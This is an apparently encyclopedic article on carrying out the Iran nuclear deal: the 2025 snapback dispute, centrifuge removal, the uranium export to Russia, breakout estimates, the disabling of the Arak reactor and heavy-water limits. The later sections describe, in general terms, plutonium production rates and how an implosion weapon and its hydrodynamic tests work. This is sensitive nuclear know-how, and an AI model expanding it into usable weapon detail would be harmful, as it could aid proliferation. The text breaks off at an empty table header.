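The restored resolutions are stricter than the JCPOA because they require Iran to suspend all enrichment. They also bring back an arms embargo. The US representative called the measures "narrowly scoped" and said their return did not rule out lifting them later through diplomacy.

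### Did the resolution expire on 18 October 2025?

Iran, Russia and China say that Resolution 2231 ended on 18 October 2025, along with the Security Council's authority over Iran's nuclear programme. They said so in a joint letter to the UN, according to Cameroon Intelligence Report's *Russia, China reject Western push to use UNSC against Iran* (2026), a reprint of an article by Iran's state broadcaster, Press TV. The E3 and the United States say that snapback had already restored the old sanctions three weeks earlier. In their *Letter dated 20 November 2025* (2025), the E3 argue that the resolution did not expire, because a completed snapback cancels paragraph 8, which would have ended it.

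Both positions follow from the same text, and the dispute depends on whether the letter of 28 August counted as a valid notification. If it did, paragraph 12 took effect and Termination Day could no longer arrive. If it did not, the resolution expired on time under paragraph 8.

The Iranian Foreign Ministry (2025) called the letter unlawful, saying the Europeans had not followed the dispute procedure. Iran's representative also told the Council that Iran had not breached the deal. Russia's foreign ministry, in a statement reproduced by Iran Watch (2025), said the letter could not be considered a notification. UN Press' *Security Council Debates Iran Nuclear Programme amid Dispute over ‘Snapback’ Sanctions* reports that Russia's representative later argued that the United States and the E3 had "stripped themselves of the right" to use snapback through their own violations. China blamed the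 American withdrawal, which it said had deprived Iran of the deal's economic benefits and left it no choice but to cut back its compliance.

The British representative replied that the resolution requires only that a participant give notice of an issue it believes to be significant non-performance. The E3 add that they started the dispute procedure on 14 January 2020 and that the deal's coordinator formally acknowledged it the same day. France denies ever violating its obligations.

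The Europeans have the better case on the wording of paragraph 11, which requires a belief and does not require the notifying state to have kept all its own promises. In paragraph 10, the Council only "encourages" the parties to use the dispute procedure. Iran's argument has more support in the JCPOA itself, which the Council attached to the resolution. Under its paragraph 37, a notification should describe the state's efforts "to exhaust the dispute resolution process". The Europeans can point to their 2020 complaint, but they left a procedure designed for about 35 days open for more than five and a half years, and the text has no rule for that. The decision to keep sanctions in 2023 also gives some support to the Russian charge, although the Europeans can defend it under paragraph 36.

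No court has ruled on the question. The Council held the vote that paragraph 11 calls for, over Russian objections, and the UN Secretariat put the old sanctions lists back online. UN practice favours the European and American reading, but Russia and China reject it and can obstruct the sanctions. The Resolution 1737 committee, which should oversee the sanctions, still had no chair in March 2026, and the United States accused Russia and China of blocking its work. That month the two countries also objected to the Council debating Iran, but they lost 11 to 2 in a procedural vote, where vetoes do not apply.

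The negotiators of 2015 found a way to restore sanctions despite Russian and Chinese vetoes, but not a way to protect the later monitoring from them. In September 2026, a day after the IAEA's board voted to refer Iran to the Security Council, there was a new effort to revive the UN's Iran sanctions committee (Massoud, 2026, *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee*). A week later, Russia and China vetoed an American draft resolution that would have extended the mandate for independent monitoring (Nichols, 2026, *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran*). Eleven Council members voted for it (Massoud, 2026, *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring of Iran*).

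The dispute also makes it harder to promise sanctions relief. When the United States and Iran signed their memorandum in June 2026, experts quoted in Arab News' *UN sanctions loom over US-Iran peace deal* (2026) warned that economic relief would have to pass through a deeply divided Security Council. Under the American and European reading, lifting the UN sanctions now takes a new resolution, which any permanent member could veto, whereas Russia and China hold that no UN sanctions remain.

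## Removing centrifuges and shipping out enriched uranium

Annex V lists the work Iran had to finish before Implementation Day only by paragraph number, and the details are in EEAS's *Annex I*. When the IAEA confirmed the work in January 2016, it went through the same list in the same order. The table covers the items on enrichment and uranium.

| Annex I paragraph | What Iran had to do | What the IAEA confirmed on 16 January 2016 |
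|---|---|---|
| 27 | Keep no more than 5,060 IR-1 centrifuges at Natanz, in no more than 30 cascades | Numbers within both limits |
| 28 | Enrich uranium to no more than 3.67% | Nothing above 3.67% at any declared site, and no enrichment at all in the main Natanz plant that day |
| 29 | Put surplus centrifuges and their pipework into storage | All of it in storage at Natanz under continuous monitoring |
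| 32–40 | Limit research to named centrifuge models in small numbers, and collect no enriched uranium from it | Research within the limits, with welded pipes that stop anyone drawing off the product |
| 41–42 | Clear the production lines at the Natanz pilot plant | One cascade disabled and another in storage |
| 45–46 | Stop enrichment at Fordow, remove all nuclear material and keep no more than 1,044 IR-1s there | No enrichment, no nuclear material and no more than 1,044 machines, all in one wing |
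| 47.1, 48.1 | Take the other centrifuges and their gas pipes out of Fordow | Both gone from the cascade lines |
| 57 | Dilute or sell all low-enriched UF6 above 300 kg | A stock of no more than 300 kg |
| 58 | Make fuel plates from the oxide enriched to 5–20%, send it abroad or dilute it | All of it dealt with in one of these ways |

Inspectors can count, weigh or look at almost everything on the list. The timing in paragraphs 33 and 34 was less clear. They let Iran test two large cascades of advanced centrifuges until 30 November 2015 or Implementation Day, whichever came later, and only then required it to remove them. But Annex V made the same two paragraphs a condition of Implementation Day. Read literally, this meant Iran could keep the machines until Implementation Day, which could not arrive until Iran had removed them. Iran removed them before the IAEA reported, which avoided the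 problem.

### From more than 19,000 centrifuges to 6,104

Iran had to cut its installed centrifuges from more than 19,000 to 6,104, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran Dismantling Centrifuges, IAEA Says*. In the table below, the earlier counts come from the IAEA's November 2015 report, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement*, and the last column comes from its January 2016 confirmation. The IR-2m is a more advanced centrifuge than the IR-1.

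| Plant and model | Before removal began | 15 November 2015 | 16 January 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natanz main plant, IR-1 | 15,420 | 11,308 | No more than 5,060 |
| Natanz main plant, IR-2m | 1,008 | 848 | None |
| Fordow, IR-1 | 2,710 | 2,452 | No more than 1,044 |

Iran gave up less current production than one might expect from these numbers, because many of the machines it removed were idle. At Natanz it had been feeding uranium to only 54 of its 90 IR-1 cascades, and those 54 held 9,156 machines. It had never fed uranium to the IR-2m cascades there, or to 12 of the 16 cascades at Fordow.

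Idle centrifuges still mattered to the powers because Iran could start them without building anything if their cascades already had pipes and a power supply. Iran had also prepared the main Natanz hall for another 36 IR-1 cascades and 12 IR-2m cascades whose centrifuges it had not yet installed, which is why paragraph 29 covered pipework as well as centrifuges.

Iran was to work with Russia to convert 348 of the 1,044 centrifuges left at Fordow to making stable isotopes, the non-radioactive forms of elements that medicine and industry use. These 348 were in two cascades that had never held uranium gas. Two more cascades would stand idle, and another two would spin without uranium until the conversion was complete. Iran also had to remove the pipes that could connect these four cascades in pairs. Under the interim deal, it had only stopped running them as linked pairs.

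### What "removed" meant

Iran could store its surplus centrifuges instead of destroying them. It moved the machines, along with the pipes that carry the uranium gas and their valves and pressure sensors, from Hall A of the main plant at Natanz to Hall B, the plant's other large production hall. Iran also stored the frequency inverters, which supply the fast-alternating current that spins the rotors, and the equipment from a withdrawal station that had not been in service. Withdrawal stations collect the gas as it leaves the cascades.

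Annex I let the IAEA monitor the stored equipment continuously for fifteen years, with seals and cameras where necessary. Iran could take an IR-1 out of storage only to replace one that had failed, and inspectors had to confirm the failure first. As long as Iran had more than 500 spare IR-1s, it could not build new ones. Inspectors also counted and numbered Iran's existing rotor tubes so they could notice if any went missing.

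Storing the centrifuges let Iran keep its property and a large supply of spares, and the powers got Iran to stop making IR-1s. But Iran could also reinstall the machines, as it did after the deal broke down. If it had destroyed them, it would first have had to make replacements in workshops that inspectors were watching.

Iran did have to disable machines at one place, the pilot plant at Natanz, a smaller plant used partly for research. Iran had linked two IR-1 cascades there to make 20% uranium. By January 2014 the pilot plant had made about 202 kg of 20% gas, and Fordow had made about 246 kg. Iran took the rotors out of one of the pilot plant's cascades, injected epoxy resin into its pipes, and removed its controls and electrical systems. The resin sets hard, so using that cascade again would require new pipes. Iran moved the other cascade to Hall B and kept the space free for research.

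The research limits mainly affected the newer centrifuge models. In November 2015 the pilot plant still had a cascade of 164 IR-4s and another of 162 IR-2ms. By January 2016 Iran had put both in storage, and for ten years it could run no more than ten IR-4s together. It could not start building up to groups of 30 of the even newer IR-6 and IR-8 until the middle of the ninth year.

### How fast Iran worked, and who objected

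Iran stopped feeding uranium into its cascades in late October for the annual stocktaking at both plants, and IAEA inspectors began checking its declared inventory. The removals began around the same time. On 2 November Ali Akbar Salehi, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, said that Iran had started the preliminary steps (*Iran begins shutting down centrifuges*, Physics Today, 2015).

A group of hard-line members of parliament had already complained in a letter to President Hassan Rouhani that Iran was dismantling its centrifuges too quickly and against the instructions of the Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, according to RFE/RL's *Iran Stops Dismantling Centrifuges After Hard-Line Criticism* (2015). They were objecting to the order of steps, because Khamenei had said that Iran should carry out the deal only after the IAEA had resolved the allegations about past weapons work, and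 the agency was not due to report on those until December.

On 10 November Alireza Zakani, who led parliament's committee on the deal, said the work at Fordow had stopped because of the letter. Ali Shamkhani, secretary of the Supreme National Security Council, said it had "stopped with a warning" but did not explain the warning. *Iran has stopped dismantling nuclear centrifuges* (Reuters, in Stabroek News, 2015) also reports that Iran had planned to begin with the machines already out of use, about 10,000 across the two plants.

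The IAEA's counts five days later are consistent with a halt at Fordow but cannot prove one. Iran had removed 258 machines there, about nine a day since Adoption Day, and World Nuclear News' *Iran removes centrifuges from enrichment plants* reports that all of them were still in the cascade hall. At Natanz it had removed 4,112 IR-1s. In The Iran Primer's *UN: Iran Dismantling Nuclear Equipment*, the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group, put the average there at about 147 a day and expected Iran to need another month and a half. The average counts every day from 18 October, so Iran probably removed more than 147 on the days when it was working.

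If there was a halt, it did not last long enough to delay the deal. The IAEA's board dealt with the past-weapons inquiry on 15 December. On 28 December, US Secretary of State John Kerry still listed the removal of enrichment equipment among the unfinished steps, but said he understood Iran was moving quickly. The IAEA confirmed the removal less than three weeks later.

### The Fordow work that could wait a year

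Before Implementation Day, Iran had to remove the surplus centrifuges and the gas pipes from Fordow. Under paragraph 15.12 of the EEAS copy of Annex V, it could wait a year to remove the electrical cabling, the control cabinets, the vacuum pumps and, in one wing, the blocks the centrifuges had stood on.

Paragraph 15.12, which covers cables and cabinets, is in the list of Iran's steps for Implementation Day, but Resolution 2231 tied the IAEA's report only to paragraphs 15.1 to 15.11. The exception was small because cables and cabinets cannot enrich uranium without centrifuges or gas pipes, although they would have saved Iran some time if it had decided to refit the plant.

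Iran's commitment to store Fordow's surplus centrifuges at Natanz is in the same two paragraphs as the deferred work. In January the IAEA confirmed that Iran had removed these centrifuges from the cascade lines, but it did not specify where they were, although it had done so for the centrifuges from Natanz.

### Three ways to get below 300 kg

The 300 kg cap on enriched UF6 also covered the equivalent in other chemical forms. The 300 kg includes the weight of the fluorine as well as the uranium. For example, 4,334 kg of UF6 contains about 2,924 kg of uranium, according to the IAEA's measurements.

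In November 2015 Iran had 8,305.6 kg of UF6 enriched up to 5%. That was about 460 kg more than the IAEA had reported in August, because Iran had kept enriching under the interim deal after the parties concluded the JCPOA. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2016) gives a starting stockpile of 10,000 kg and a cut of 98%, measured against a cap that also covers other chemical forms.

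Iran could dilute its surplus enriched uranium gas to the level of natural uranium, which would undo all the enrichment work. It could instead sell the gas abroad in return for natural uranium, which would also give up the enrichment but would provide raw material and let Iran present the deal as trade. Iran used the second method for most of the stock.

The third method applied to the oxide that Iran had made from its 20% gas. Annex I allowed Iran to turn this oxide into fuel plates for the Tehran Research Reactor, a small reactor that produces medical isotopes. The plates contain uranium oxide mixed with aluminium. According to the IAEA, Iran had already irradiated all the finished plates by January 2016. Irradiated fuel is intensely radioactive, so recovering its uranium would be much harder and more dangerous. Iran also promised that for fifteen years it would not build any facility to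 convert plates or scrap back into gas.

Making the plates produced a lot of scrap. According to the IAEA's November figures, Iran had fed gas enriched to 20%, containing about 228 kg of uranium, into the conversion process. About 163 kg came out as usable oxide, and another 55 kg ended up in solid and liquid scrap. Under paragraph 58, scrap that could not go into plates had to leave the country or be diluted to 3.67% or less. Without this rule, Iran could have met its limit on oxide and still kept a useful amount of 20% uranium as scrap. Small amounts of material in awkward forms were still a problem, and the Joint Commission reportedly exempted some of them.

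The reactor would still need new fuel. If Iran could not buy it, the other parties would supply 20% oxide in lots of about 5 kg. They would send a new lot only after the IAEA had verified that Iran had mixed the previous one with aluminium or made it into targets, the pieces of uranium that a reactor irradiates to produce isotopes. Repeating this check for the life of the reactor would limit Iran to about 5 kg of unprocessed fresh oxide at a time.

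### The shipment of 28 December 2015

The main shipment left Iran by sea for Russia on 28 December. Kerry said in *Secretary of State Kerry's Update on Progress Toward Implementation Day of JCPOA* (2015) that it carried over 25,000 pounds (about 11 tonnes) of low-enriched material, including all of Iran's 20% enriched uranium that was not already in finished fuel plates. *Iran ships uranium to Russia under nuclear deal* reports that a State Department spokesman described the cargo as a mixture of 5% and 20% enriched uranium, scrap metal and unfinished plates.

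*Iran ships uranium to Russia under nuclear deal* (Clark) quotes a smaller figure from Iran's ISNA news agency, which reported that 8.5 tonnes went out and about 140 tons of natural uranium came back. The 8.5 tonnes is close to the IAEA's November count for the gas, so ISNA may have left out the scrap and other forms.

The figures for what Iran received also differ. Nuclear Engineering International reported that Behrouz Kamalvandi, spokesman for Iran's atomic energy organisation, told reporters Iran had imported 200 tonnes of yellowcake (uranium ore concentrate) from Russia and Kazakhstan. The last 60 tonnes came from Kazakhstan on the day of the shipment. ISNA's figure of 140 tons would fit this account if it covered only the Russian yellowcake.

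Iran could remove centrifuges on its own, but it needed other countries to complete the uranium exchange. Russia took the enriched material and supplied natural uranium, as did Kazakhstan in smaller part. Norway contributed money and helped manage some of the transactions, and Kerry also thanked Azerbaijan for its help. Without a buyer, Iran could have diluted the gas, but it would have received nothing in return.

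Some commentators saw the natural uranium as a loophole. Salehi later said that Iran had received 210 tons over the previous year and expected a final 149 tons from Russia, which would leave it with 60% more uranium than before the deal. The Middle East Institute wrote that such claims reinforced concerns about gaps in the JCPOA. The agreement allowed these deliveries because its cap covers only enriched uranium. But Iran already had plenty of natural uranium. By November 2015 it had produced 550 tonnes of natural UF6 and sent only 185 tonnes of that to Natanz. More would have mattered for a much larger enrichment programme in later years, but it did little to help Iran build one bomb faster.

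Iran's 20% uranium remained in Russia. Ali Asghar Zarean, a deputy head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, said that Russia would return it in 5 kg shipments as Iran needed it, the same quantity specified in Annex I's fuel arrangement.

### How Iran could export uranium while under sanctions

In December 2015, UN sanctions on nuclear trade with Iran were still in force, and Iran had to ship enriched uranium abroad, among other steps, before they would end. The shipment therefore needed an exception to the sanctions.

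The UN Security Council had dealt with this in Resolution 2231 the previous July. Paragraph 21 exempted three activities from the old sanctions straight away:

- the export of Iran's enriched uranium above 300 kg in return for natural uranium
- the conversion of two cascades at Fordow to stable isotopes
- the modernisation of the Arak reactor

The exemption applied to the states in the deal and to other UN members "acting in coordination with them". That wording covered Kazakhstan and Norway, which were not parties to the deal.

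Under paragraph 22, participating governments had to give the Council's Iran sanctions committee, and the Joint Commission once it existed, ten days' notice. They also had to follow international guidelines on nuclear exports and secure the right to check how and where Iran used anything they supplied. Paragraph 23 covered other transfers that Iran might need for its listed steps, but the committee had to approve each one beforehand.

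The exemptions were so narrow that Iran gained little from them beyond the ability to carry out its side of the deal. They had no end date of their own, and under paragraph 24 they would survive even if snapback restored the old sanctions. UN rules would therefore still allow Iran to ship out enriched uranium after the deal collapsed.

### How long would Iran need for one bomb?

American officials summed up the effect of this work using breakout time, the estimated time a state would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. It doesn't include the time needed to build the weapon.

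The time a state needs to enrich enough uranium for a weapon depends on how much enrichment work remains, which a stock of enriched uranium reduces, and on how quickly its centrifuges can do that work. If Iran had kept more than eight tonnes of low-enriched gas, even 5,060 centrifuges would have had less work left to do. If it had kept all 19,000 centrifuges but no stock, it would have had to start from natural uranium, though with far more machines. According to the United Nations' *7488th Meeting (AM)*, the US representative said in July 2015 that the deal would cut the centrifuges by two thirds and shrink the stockpile from enough for ten weapons to a fraction of what one would need.

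At the start of the interim deal, Olli Heinonen estimated that Iran would need three months to produce enough fissile material for one nuclear weapon. In *Statement from Secretary Moniz on Implementation Day* (2016), US Energy Secretary Ernest Moniz gave a similar estimate of two to three months before the deal, and at least one year once Iran had finished its steps.

Kerry had said in December that the shipment to Russia by itself more than tripled Iran's earlier breakout time of two to three months. By his account, the shipment produced most of the gain. But Iran had removed thousands of centrifuges by then, and Kerry did not state how many his comparison assumed. The effects of the shipment and the removals cannot be cleanly separated, because a smaller uranium stock delays a state more when it has fewer centrifuges.

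Neither statement included the calculation behind the one-year figure, which depends on assumptions about which experts can reasonably differ. One is how much uranium a bomb needs. Chin and Lincy's 4,000 separative work units is a common planning figure, but a skilled designer might need less, which would shorten the time. Another is how well the ageing IR-1 centrifuges would perform if Iran rushed to enrich enough uranium for a bomb.

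Critics of the deal focused on the centrifuges stored in Hall B. A breakout time of one year was plausible if Iran used only the machines still installed, but reinstalling the stored ones, especially the thousand or so IR-2ms, would raise its output month by month and shorten that time. How quickly Iran removed the machines is a poor guide to how quickly it could have reinstalled them, because engineers must reconnect the pipes and test them for leaks before a cascade can run.

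Supporters of the deal could answer that Iran could not have reinstalled centrifuges unnoticed. The IAEA monitored the stored machines continuously and could enter the Natanz buildings daily on request. Reinstallation would have alerted the powers on the first day, leaving them most of the remaining time to respond. This answer holds only for declared sites, because a hidden plant with its own supply of uranium would make any time estimate based on Natanz and Fordow too long.

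The two sides also differed over how long the gain would last. Kerry said in *Secretary of State Kerry's Remarks on Implementation Day* (2016) that each of Iran's pathways to a bomb had been "verifiably closed down". Three months earlier, the Wisconsin Project had objected in *Iran Nuclear Deal Takes Effect* that the agreement did not permanently block them, since Iran could build a large enrichment programme after ten years. Khamenei had asked the government in October 2015 to plan for 190,000 separative work units a year within fifteen years. The Wisconsin Project estimated that this capacity, if Iran turned it to weapons, could produce enough fuel for almost 50 bombs a year. In the meantime, Iran kept to its centrifuge limits. The United Nations later recorded two quarterly IAEA reports in which inspectors still found no more than 5,060 IR-1s installed at Natanz and no nuclear material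 at Fordow.

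## Disabling the Arak reactor core

The work at Natanz and Fordow dealt with uranium, while the unfinished 40-megawatt reactor at Arak, which the IAEA calls the IR-40, could have produced plutonium. Before the main sanctions relief began, Iran had to remove the reactor's central vessel and fill it with concrete. In return, the powers promised in writing to help Iran build a reactor on the same site that would make far less plutonium.

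### Why an unfinished reactor mattered

Natural uranium contains about 140 atoms of uranium-238 for every atom of uranium-235. *A Win-Win Solution for Iran's Arak Reactor*, by Ahmad, von Hippel and colleagues, explains that in a heavy-water reactor fueled with natural uranium, almost every neutron not needed to sustain the chain reaction ends up making plutonium. India, Israel and Pakistan all made plutonium for weapons in reactors of this basic type. India's CIRUS, also a 40-megawatt reactor, produced about one bomb's worth a year on average between 1963 and 2010.

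Ahmad and Glaser (2015), in *A Conversion Proposal for Iran's IR-40 Reactor with Reduced Plutonium Production*, estimate that the original Arak design would have made 7–9 kg of plutonium a year. The IAEA assumes 8 kg for a first, simple weapon, so the reactor could have supplied about one bomb a year. Ahmad and colleagues calculate that after three refuellings the site could have held up to 50 kg, including plutonium in the fuel still in the core, which is enough for about six bombs. Most of it would have been below weapons grade but still usable in a weapon.

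To use any of the plutonium, Iran would have needed a reprocessing plant. Ahmad and colleagues found no evidence that it was building one, but they thought it could build a small, crude one in secret. The IAEA assumes that separating enough plutonium for one weapon takes one to three months. The JCPOA therefore also limited hot cells, the shielded chambers where technicians handle radioactive material by remote control. For fifteen years, Iran would need the Joint Commission's approval for any hot cell larger than six cubic metres.

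Iran's power reactor at Bushehr was also a possible source of plutonium. It is 75 times as powerful as Arak, and a year's fuel taken out early could contain about 50 kg of weapons-grade plutonium. But Bushehr was already running under quarterly IAEA inspections, and Russia had agreed to take back the reactor's spent fuel. Arak had no such arrangement when the talks began.

France, Germany and the United Kingdom had offered Iran a light-water research reactor in 2005, and the six powers were still proposing one in 2014. Iran refused to scrap Arak, although Salehi said he was open to design changes that would reduce its plutonium. A heavy-water reactor in Algeria provided a precedent. When the United States discovered in 1991 that China was building it, China said it would run at 15 megawatts on uranium enriched to 3%. American officials calculated that it would make slightly less than 1 kg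 of plutonium a year at that power and with that fuel.

Ahmad and colleagues proposed the same kind of change for Arak, with enriched fuel and half the power or less. Plutonium output would fall below 1 kg a year, and Iran could keep the original vessel. They estimated that cheating would take Iran at least a year, because it would have to make and load about 2,700 natural uranium rods, run the reactor at 40 megawatts for nine months and then separate the plutonium. The JCPOA adopted the enriched fuel and the lower power but also required Iran to give up the vessel.

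### What Iran had to do, and what inspectors could see

That vessel is the calandria, a large tank that holds the heavy water. The fuel tubes run through it, so its dimensions largely determine what kind of core the reactor can have. The table lists the Arak steps that came before Implementation Day, with the paragraph of Annex I for each.

| Step | What inspectors could check | What Iran would need to reverse it |
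|---|---|---|
| Remove the calandria, fill its openings with concrete and keep it in Iran (3) | The vessel itself, outside the reactor | A new vessel |
| Make and test no more fuel for the original design (10) | Activity at the fuel plant in Esfahan | A working fuel line |
| Store the existing pellets and fuel assemblies (10) | The stored items, under continuous monitoring | To break IAEA monitoring |
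| Change the fuel line so that it cannot make the old fuel (10) | The altered equipment | To refit the line |
| Hold no more than 130 tonnes of heavy water (14) | The stock, and the output of the plant that makes it (15) | To keep the plant running |

Paragraph 3 required Iran to fill the openings with concrete so that the IAEA could verify that the calandria "will not be usable for a future nuclear application". Inspectors could check this by examining the calandria, without having to judge Iran's plans. Because it stayed in Iran, the country kept its property and inspectors could examine it again. In September 2016 the IAEA recorded that the calandria was still there and that the old fuel was still under monitoring.

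The calandria was harder to restore than anything at the enrichment plants except perhaps the cascade Iran had filled with resin. Iran could reconnect the centrifuges in Hall B and enrich the natural uranium it had received from Russia and Kazakhstan, but it could not expect to reuse a precision vessel after chipping out the concrete. It had installed the calandria only in June 2013, almost nine years after it began building at the site. Since the reactor had never run, the vessel was not radioactive, and workers could take it out in days. After a year of operation, removing it would have been slow and dangerous, and the spent fuel would already have contained plutonium.

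### The document Iran wanted first

Khamenei's condition that the IAEA first settle the questions about past weapons work also covered Arak. In his letter to President Rouhani on 21 October 2015, which appears in The Iran Primer's *Khamenei Approves Nuclear Deal*, he also required the parties to first sign "a firm and secure agreement" on the reactor's replacement, with sufficient guarantees that they would carry it out.

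Annex I required an official document on the project before Implementation Day. The atomic energy bodies of China and Iran and the US Department of Energy first issued a joint statement of intent, in which they restated that Iran would own and manage the project (text at Iran Watch). The foreign ministers of Iran and the six powers, with the EU's High Representative, then signed the official document separately on 13, 17 and 18 November, according to The Japan Times (2015). It took effect once all of them had signed.

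The document divided the work among the countries. Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, reported that China would take part in the redesign and construction, while the United States would provide technical support and review the design. France, Germany and the United Kingdom would join the review, and Russia would act as a consultant. China and the United States would co-chair the working group that ran the project, according to the State Department. Kamalvandi, the Iranian spokesman, expected the main design to take a year and its approval another three months.

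Under Annex I, the new reactor would run at no more than 20 megawatts on uranium enriched to 3.67%. Its core would hold about 350 kg of uranium dioxide, compared with roughly 10 tonnes in the reconstruction of the original design that Ahmad and colleagues used, so it would contain far less uranium-238 that could turn into plutonium. Their results for similar fuel suggest the reactor would produce about 1 kg of plutonium a year, so making enough for one weapon would take about eight years. Iran also had to ship the spent fuel abroad within a year of unloading it, or whenever the receiving country judged it safe to move.

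Iran had some protection against delay, because it could take the final design to the dispute procedure if the Joint Commission did not approve it within three months. The powers kept some control too, because the partnership would make the first load of fuel outside Iran. But before the gate Iran received only signatures, with the contracts to follow. Annex I also made the powers' help subject to their "national laws", a condition that mattered a great deal after 2018.

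On 11 January 2016, a senior official denied reports that Iran had removed the core and said that Iran was still working on a deal for the redesign, according to AFP's *Iran says reactor core removed in key step for deal* (2016). The next day, Foreign Minister Zarif told Kerry that the vessel was out, Kerry said in a speech covered by Al-Monitor (2016). Kamalvandi said that workers filled the openings with concrete on 13 January. Xinhua's *Iran removes core of Arak heavy water reactor* (2016) quotes him as saying that inspectors would begin their checks on 14 January. The IAEA confirmed the result on 16 January, three days after the concrete was poured, along with the other steps on its list.

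Iran therefore waited only three days for sanctions relief after taking the step that was hardest to reverse, and the legal measures for that relief had been in place since October. But the new reactor, also part of the exchange, would take years, and Iran had already given up the old core when that part began. Iran and China signed a basic agreement on the redesign later that month, during President Xi Jinping's visit to Tehran, according to Arms Control Today's *Iran Nuclear Deal Implemented* (2016).

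### Going over 130 tonnes

The heavy-water limit was the first limit in the deal that Iran exceeded. The calandria had to pass only one inspection, but Iran was still making heavy water at a plant with a nominal capacity of 16 tonnes a year, so its stock could be within the limit on 16 January and over it a few weeks later.

| Date in 2016 | Heavy water in Iran | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 16 January | No more than 130 tonnes | The IAEA confirms Iran's first steps |
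| 17 February | 130.9 tonnes | 20 tonnes already sealed for export |
| 24 February | Below 130 tonnes | The 20 tonnes leave Iran |
| 30 August | 126.5 tonnes | Within the limit |
| 25 October | 130.0 tonnes | At the limit |
| 8 November | 130.1 tonnes | Over the limit again |
| 19 November | Below 130 tonnes | 11 tonnes leave Iran |

At its nominal rate, the plant would have made about 1.4 tonnes in the 32 days between the first two measurements. Iran's stock was probably almost at the ceiling on Implementation Day.

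Neither excess brought Iran closer to a bomb. The second, about 100 kg, was roughly two days' production, and Iran had no reactor to use the heavy water in. But the IAEA's Director General, Yukiya Amano, had warned Salehi about it on 2 November, six days before the agency measured the excess, according to the IAEA (2016). The Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of the IAEA’s Fourth Iran Deal Report* calls the excess a violation and criticizes Iran for continuing production for two weeks after it knew it had reached the cap. AFP's *UN watchdog chides Iran on nuclear deal* reports that Amano told the IAEA's board that the parties should avoid such situations to keep international confidence in the deal.

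Whether Iran violated the deal by holding more than 130 tonnes of heavy water depends on paragraph 14, which the negotiators worded more loosely than the enrichment limits. Iran agreed to keep its stock of enriched uranium under 300 kg. For heavy water, the negotiators wrote that Iran's needs "are estimated to be 130 metric tonnes" and that it would make any excess available for export. On a literal reading, Iran could hold 131 tonnes if it was offering the extra tonne for sale. *Iran once again exceeds a nuclear deal limit* (Murphy, 2016) therefore called the figure a soft limit. The IAEA still measured Iran against 130 tonnes in every report, and Iran shipped water out each time it went over.

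There was also a dispute over whether the limit covered heavy water that Iran had sent abroad without a buyer. By the IAEA's fifth report, Iran had 124.2 tonnes at home and 11 tonnes abroad, 135.2 tonnes in all. The Institute for Science and International Security argues in *Analysis of the IAEA’s Fifth Iran Nuclear Deal Report* that the limit covered the total. Paragraph 14 gives that reading some support, because it requires Iran to deliver the excess "to the international buyer". But the limit was meant to keep heavy water away from a reactor in Iran, and water stored in another country could not supply one.

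The IAEA's checks on the exports also improved. After the February shipment, *IAEA Takes a Light Touch on Iran's Heavy Water* (2016), published by FDD, a Washington think tank opposed to the deal, pointed to a footnote showing that the agency had not yet verified the quantity shipped. In November, inspectors sealed the 11 tonnes before they left, and on 6 December they verified them at their destination, according to the IAEA (2016).

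### The reactor that never started

When the United States left the JCPOA in May 2018, its secondary sanctions again threatened foreign companies, including the Chinese ones working on Arak. The Trump administration at first issued waivers that let the project continue, and the United Kingdom replaced the United States as co-chair of the working group. On 27 May 2020 Secretary of State Mike Pompeo announced that the Arak waivers would end after 60 days. The administration cited Iran's growing nuclear work, and other opponents of the deal had long argued that the waivers legitimised Iran's programme. However, the Arak project was meant to reduce plutonium production, and the United States had helped design it. The Biden administration restored the waivers in February 2022.

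In a television interview in January 2019, Salehi claimed that Iran had secretly bought spare tubes to replace those it had to fill with concrete, and that pictures of concrete in the reactor pit were doctored. The claim about the pictures does not contradict the IAEA, because Iran had to fill the openings in the removed vessel, not the pit, and inspectors had examined the vessel. The claim about the tubes is harder to dismiss, because paragraph 3 covers the "existing calandria" and the list that the IAEA certified did not include spare parts. Inspectors could therefore have confirmed every item without finding the tubes. Spare tubes would have shortened a rebuild, though Iran would still have needed a vessel to put them in. Salehi also had a political reason to exaggerate, since hard-liners had accused the government of giving too much away.

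Iran kept building the reactor. According to Avaz's *IAEA potvrdila*, a Bosnian news report, Iran told the IAEA that it planned to have the reactor, by then renamed Khondab, in operation in 2026. Israel bombed the reactor on 19 June 2025. The IAEA said the strike had no radiological effect because the reactor was not operating and contained no nuclear material. It first reported no damage to the heavy-water plant next door, but later said that important buildings there, including the distillation unit, were damaged.

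Israel struck the heavy-water plant again on 27 March 2026 because it had detected repairs, its army said. The IAEA concluded that the plant was severely damaged and no longer operational (JNS, *IAEA*), basing its damage assessment on satellite images (UNN, *IAEA confirms serious damage to Iranian nuclear facility in Khondab*). In June 2026, the Associated Press reported that inspectors had not been able to visit the nuclear sites hit in the war (*IAEA has been unable to inspect Iran's nuclear facilities hit in war*).

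## Closing the file on possible military dimensions

While Iran was removing centrifuges in the autumn of 2015, the IAEA was finishing a separate inquiry into whether Iranian engineers had once tried to design a nuclear weapon. Diplomats called it the file on "possible military dimensions", or PMD. Inspectors could count centrifuges, but most of the suspected weapons work had ended twelve years earlier, and Iran denied it had ever happened. The negotiators required Iran to take part in the inquiry by a fixed date, but did not make sanctions relief depend on what Iran admitted.

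### What the IAEA suspected

The IAEA had set out its case in an annex to its November 2011 report, using information from member states, Iran and its own work that it judged "overall, credible". Its *Final Assessment on Past and Present Outstanding Issues regarding Iran’s Nuclear Programme* (2015) covers the same twelve areas and adds what inspectors had learned since.

The evidence about Iran's past work pointed to an implosion weapon, in which high explosives surround a core of highly enriched uranium. The explosives go off at almost the same instant and squeeze the core until a chain reaction can spread rapidly through it. The designers need detonators that fire within a millionth of a second of each other, a way to set off the whole layer of explosive evenly, and a source of neutrons to start the reaction. They can check the design without a nuclear explosion by setting off the explosives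 around a dummy core and photographing how it collapses, which is called a hydrodynamic test.

According to this information, the work began in the late 1980s at Iran's Physics Research Centre. In the early 2000s it came together in the AMAD Plan, under Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, and it stopped in late 2003. The table covers the areas where inspectors learned most.

| Area | What the information suggested | Iran's answer | IAEA finding, December 2015 |
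|---|---|---|---|
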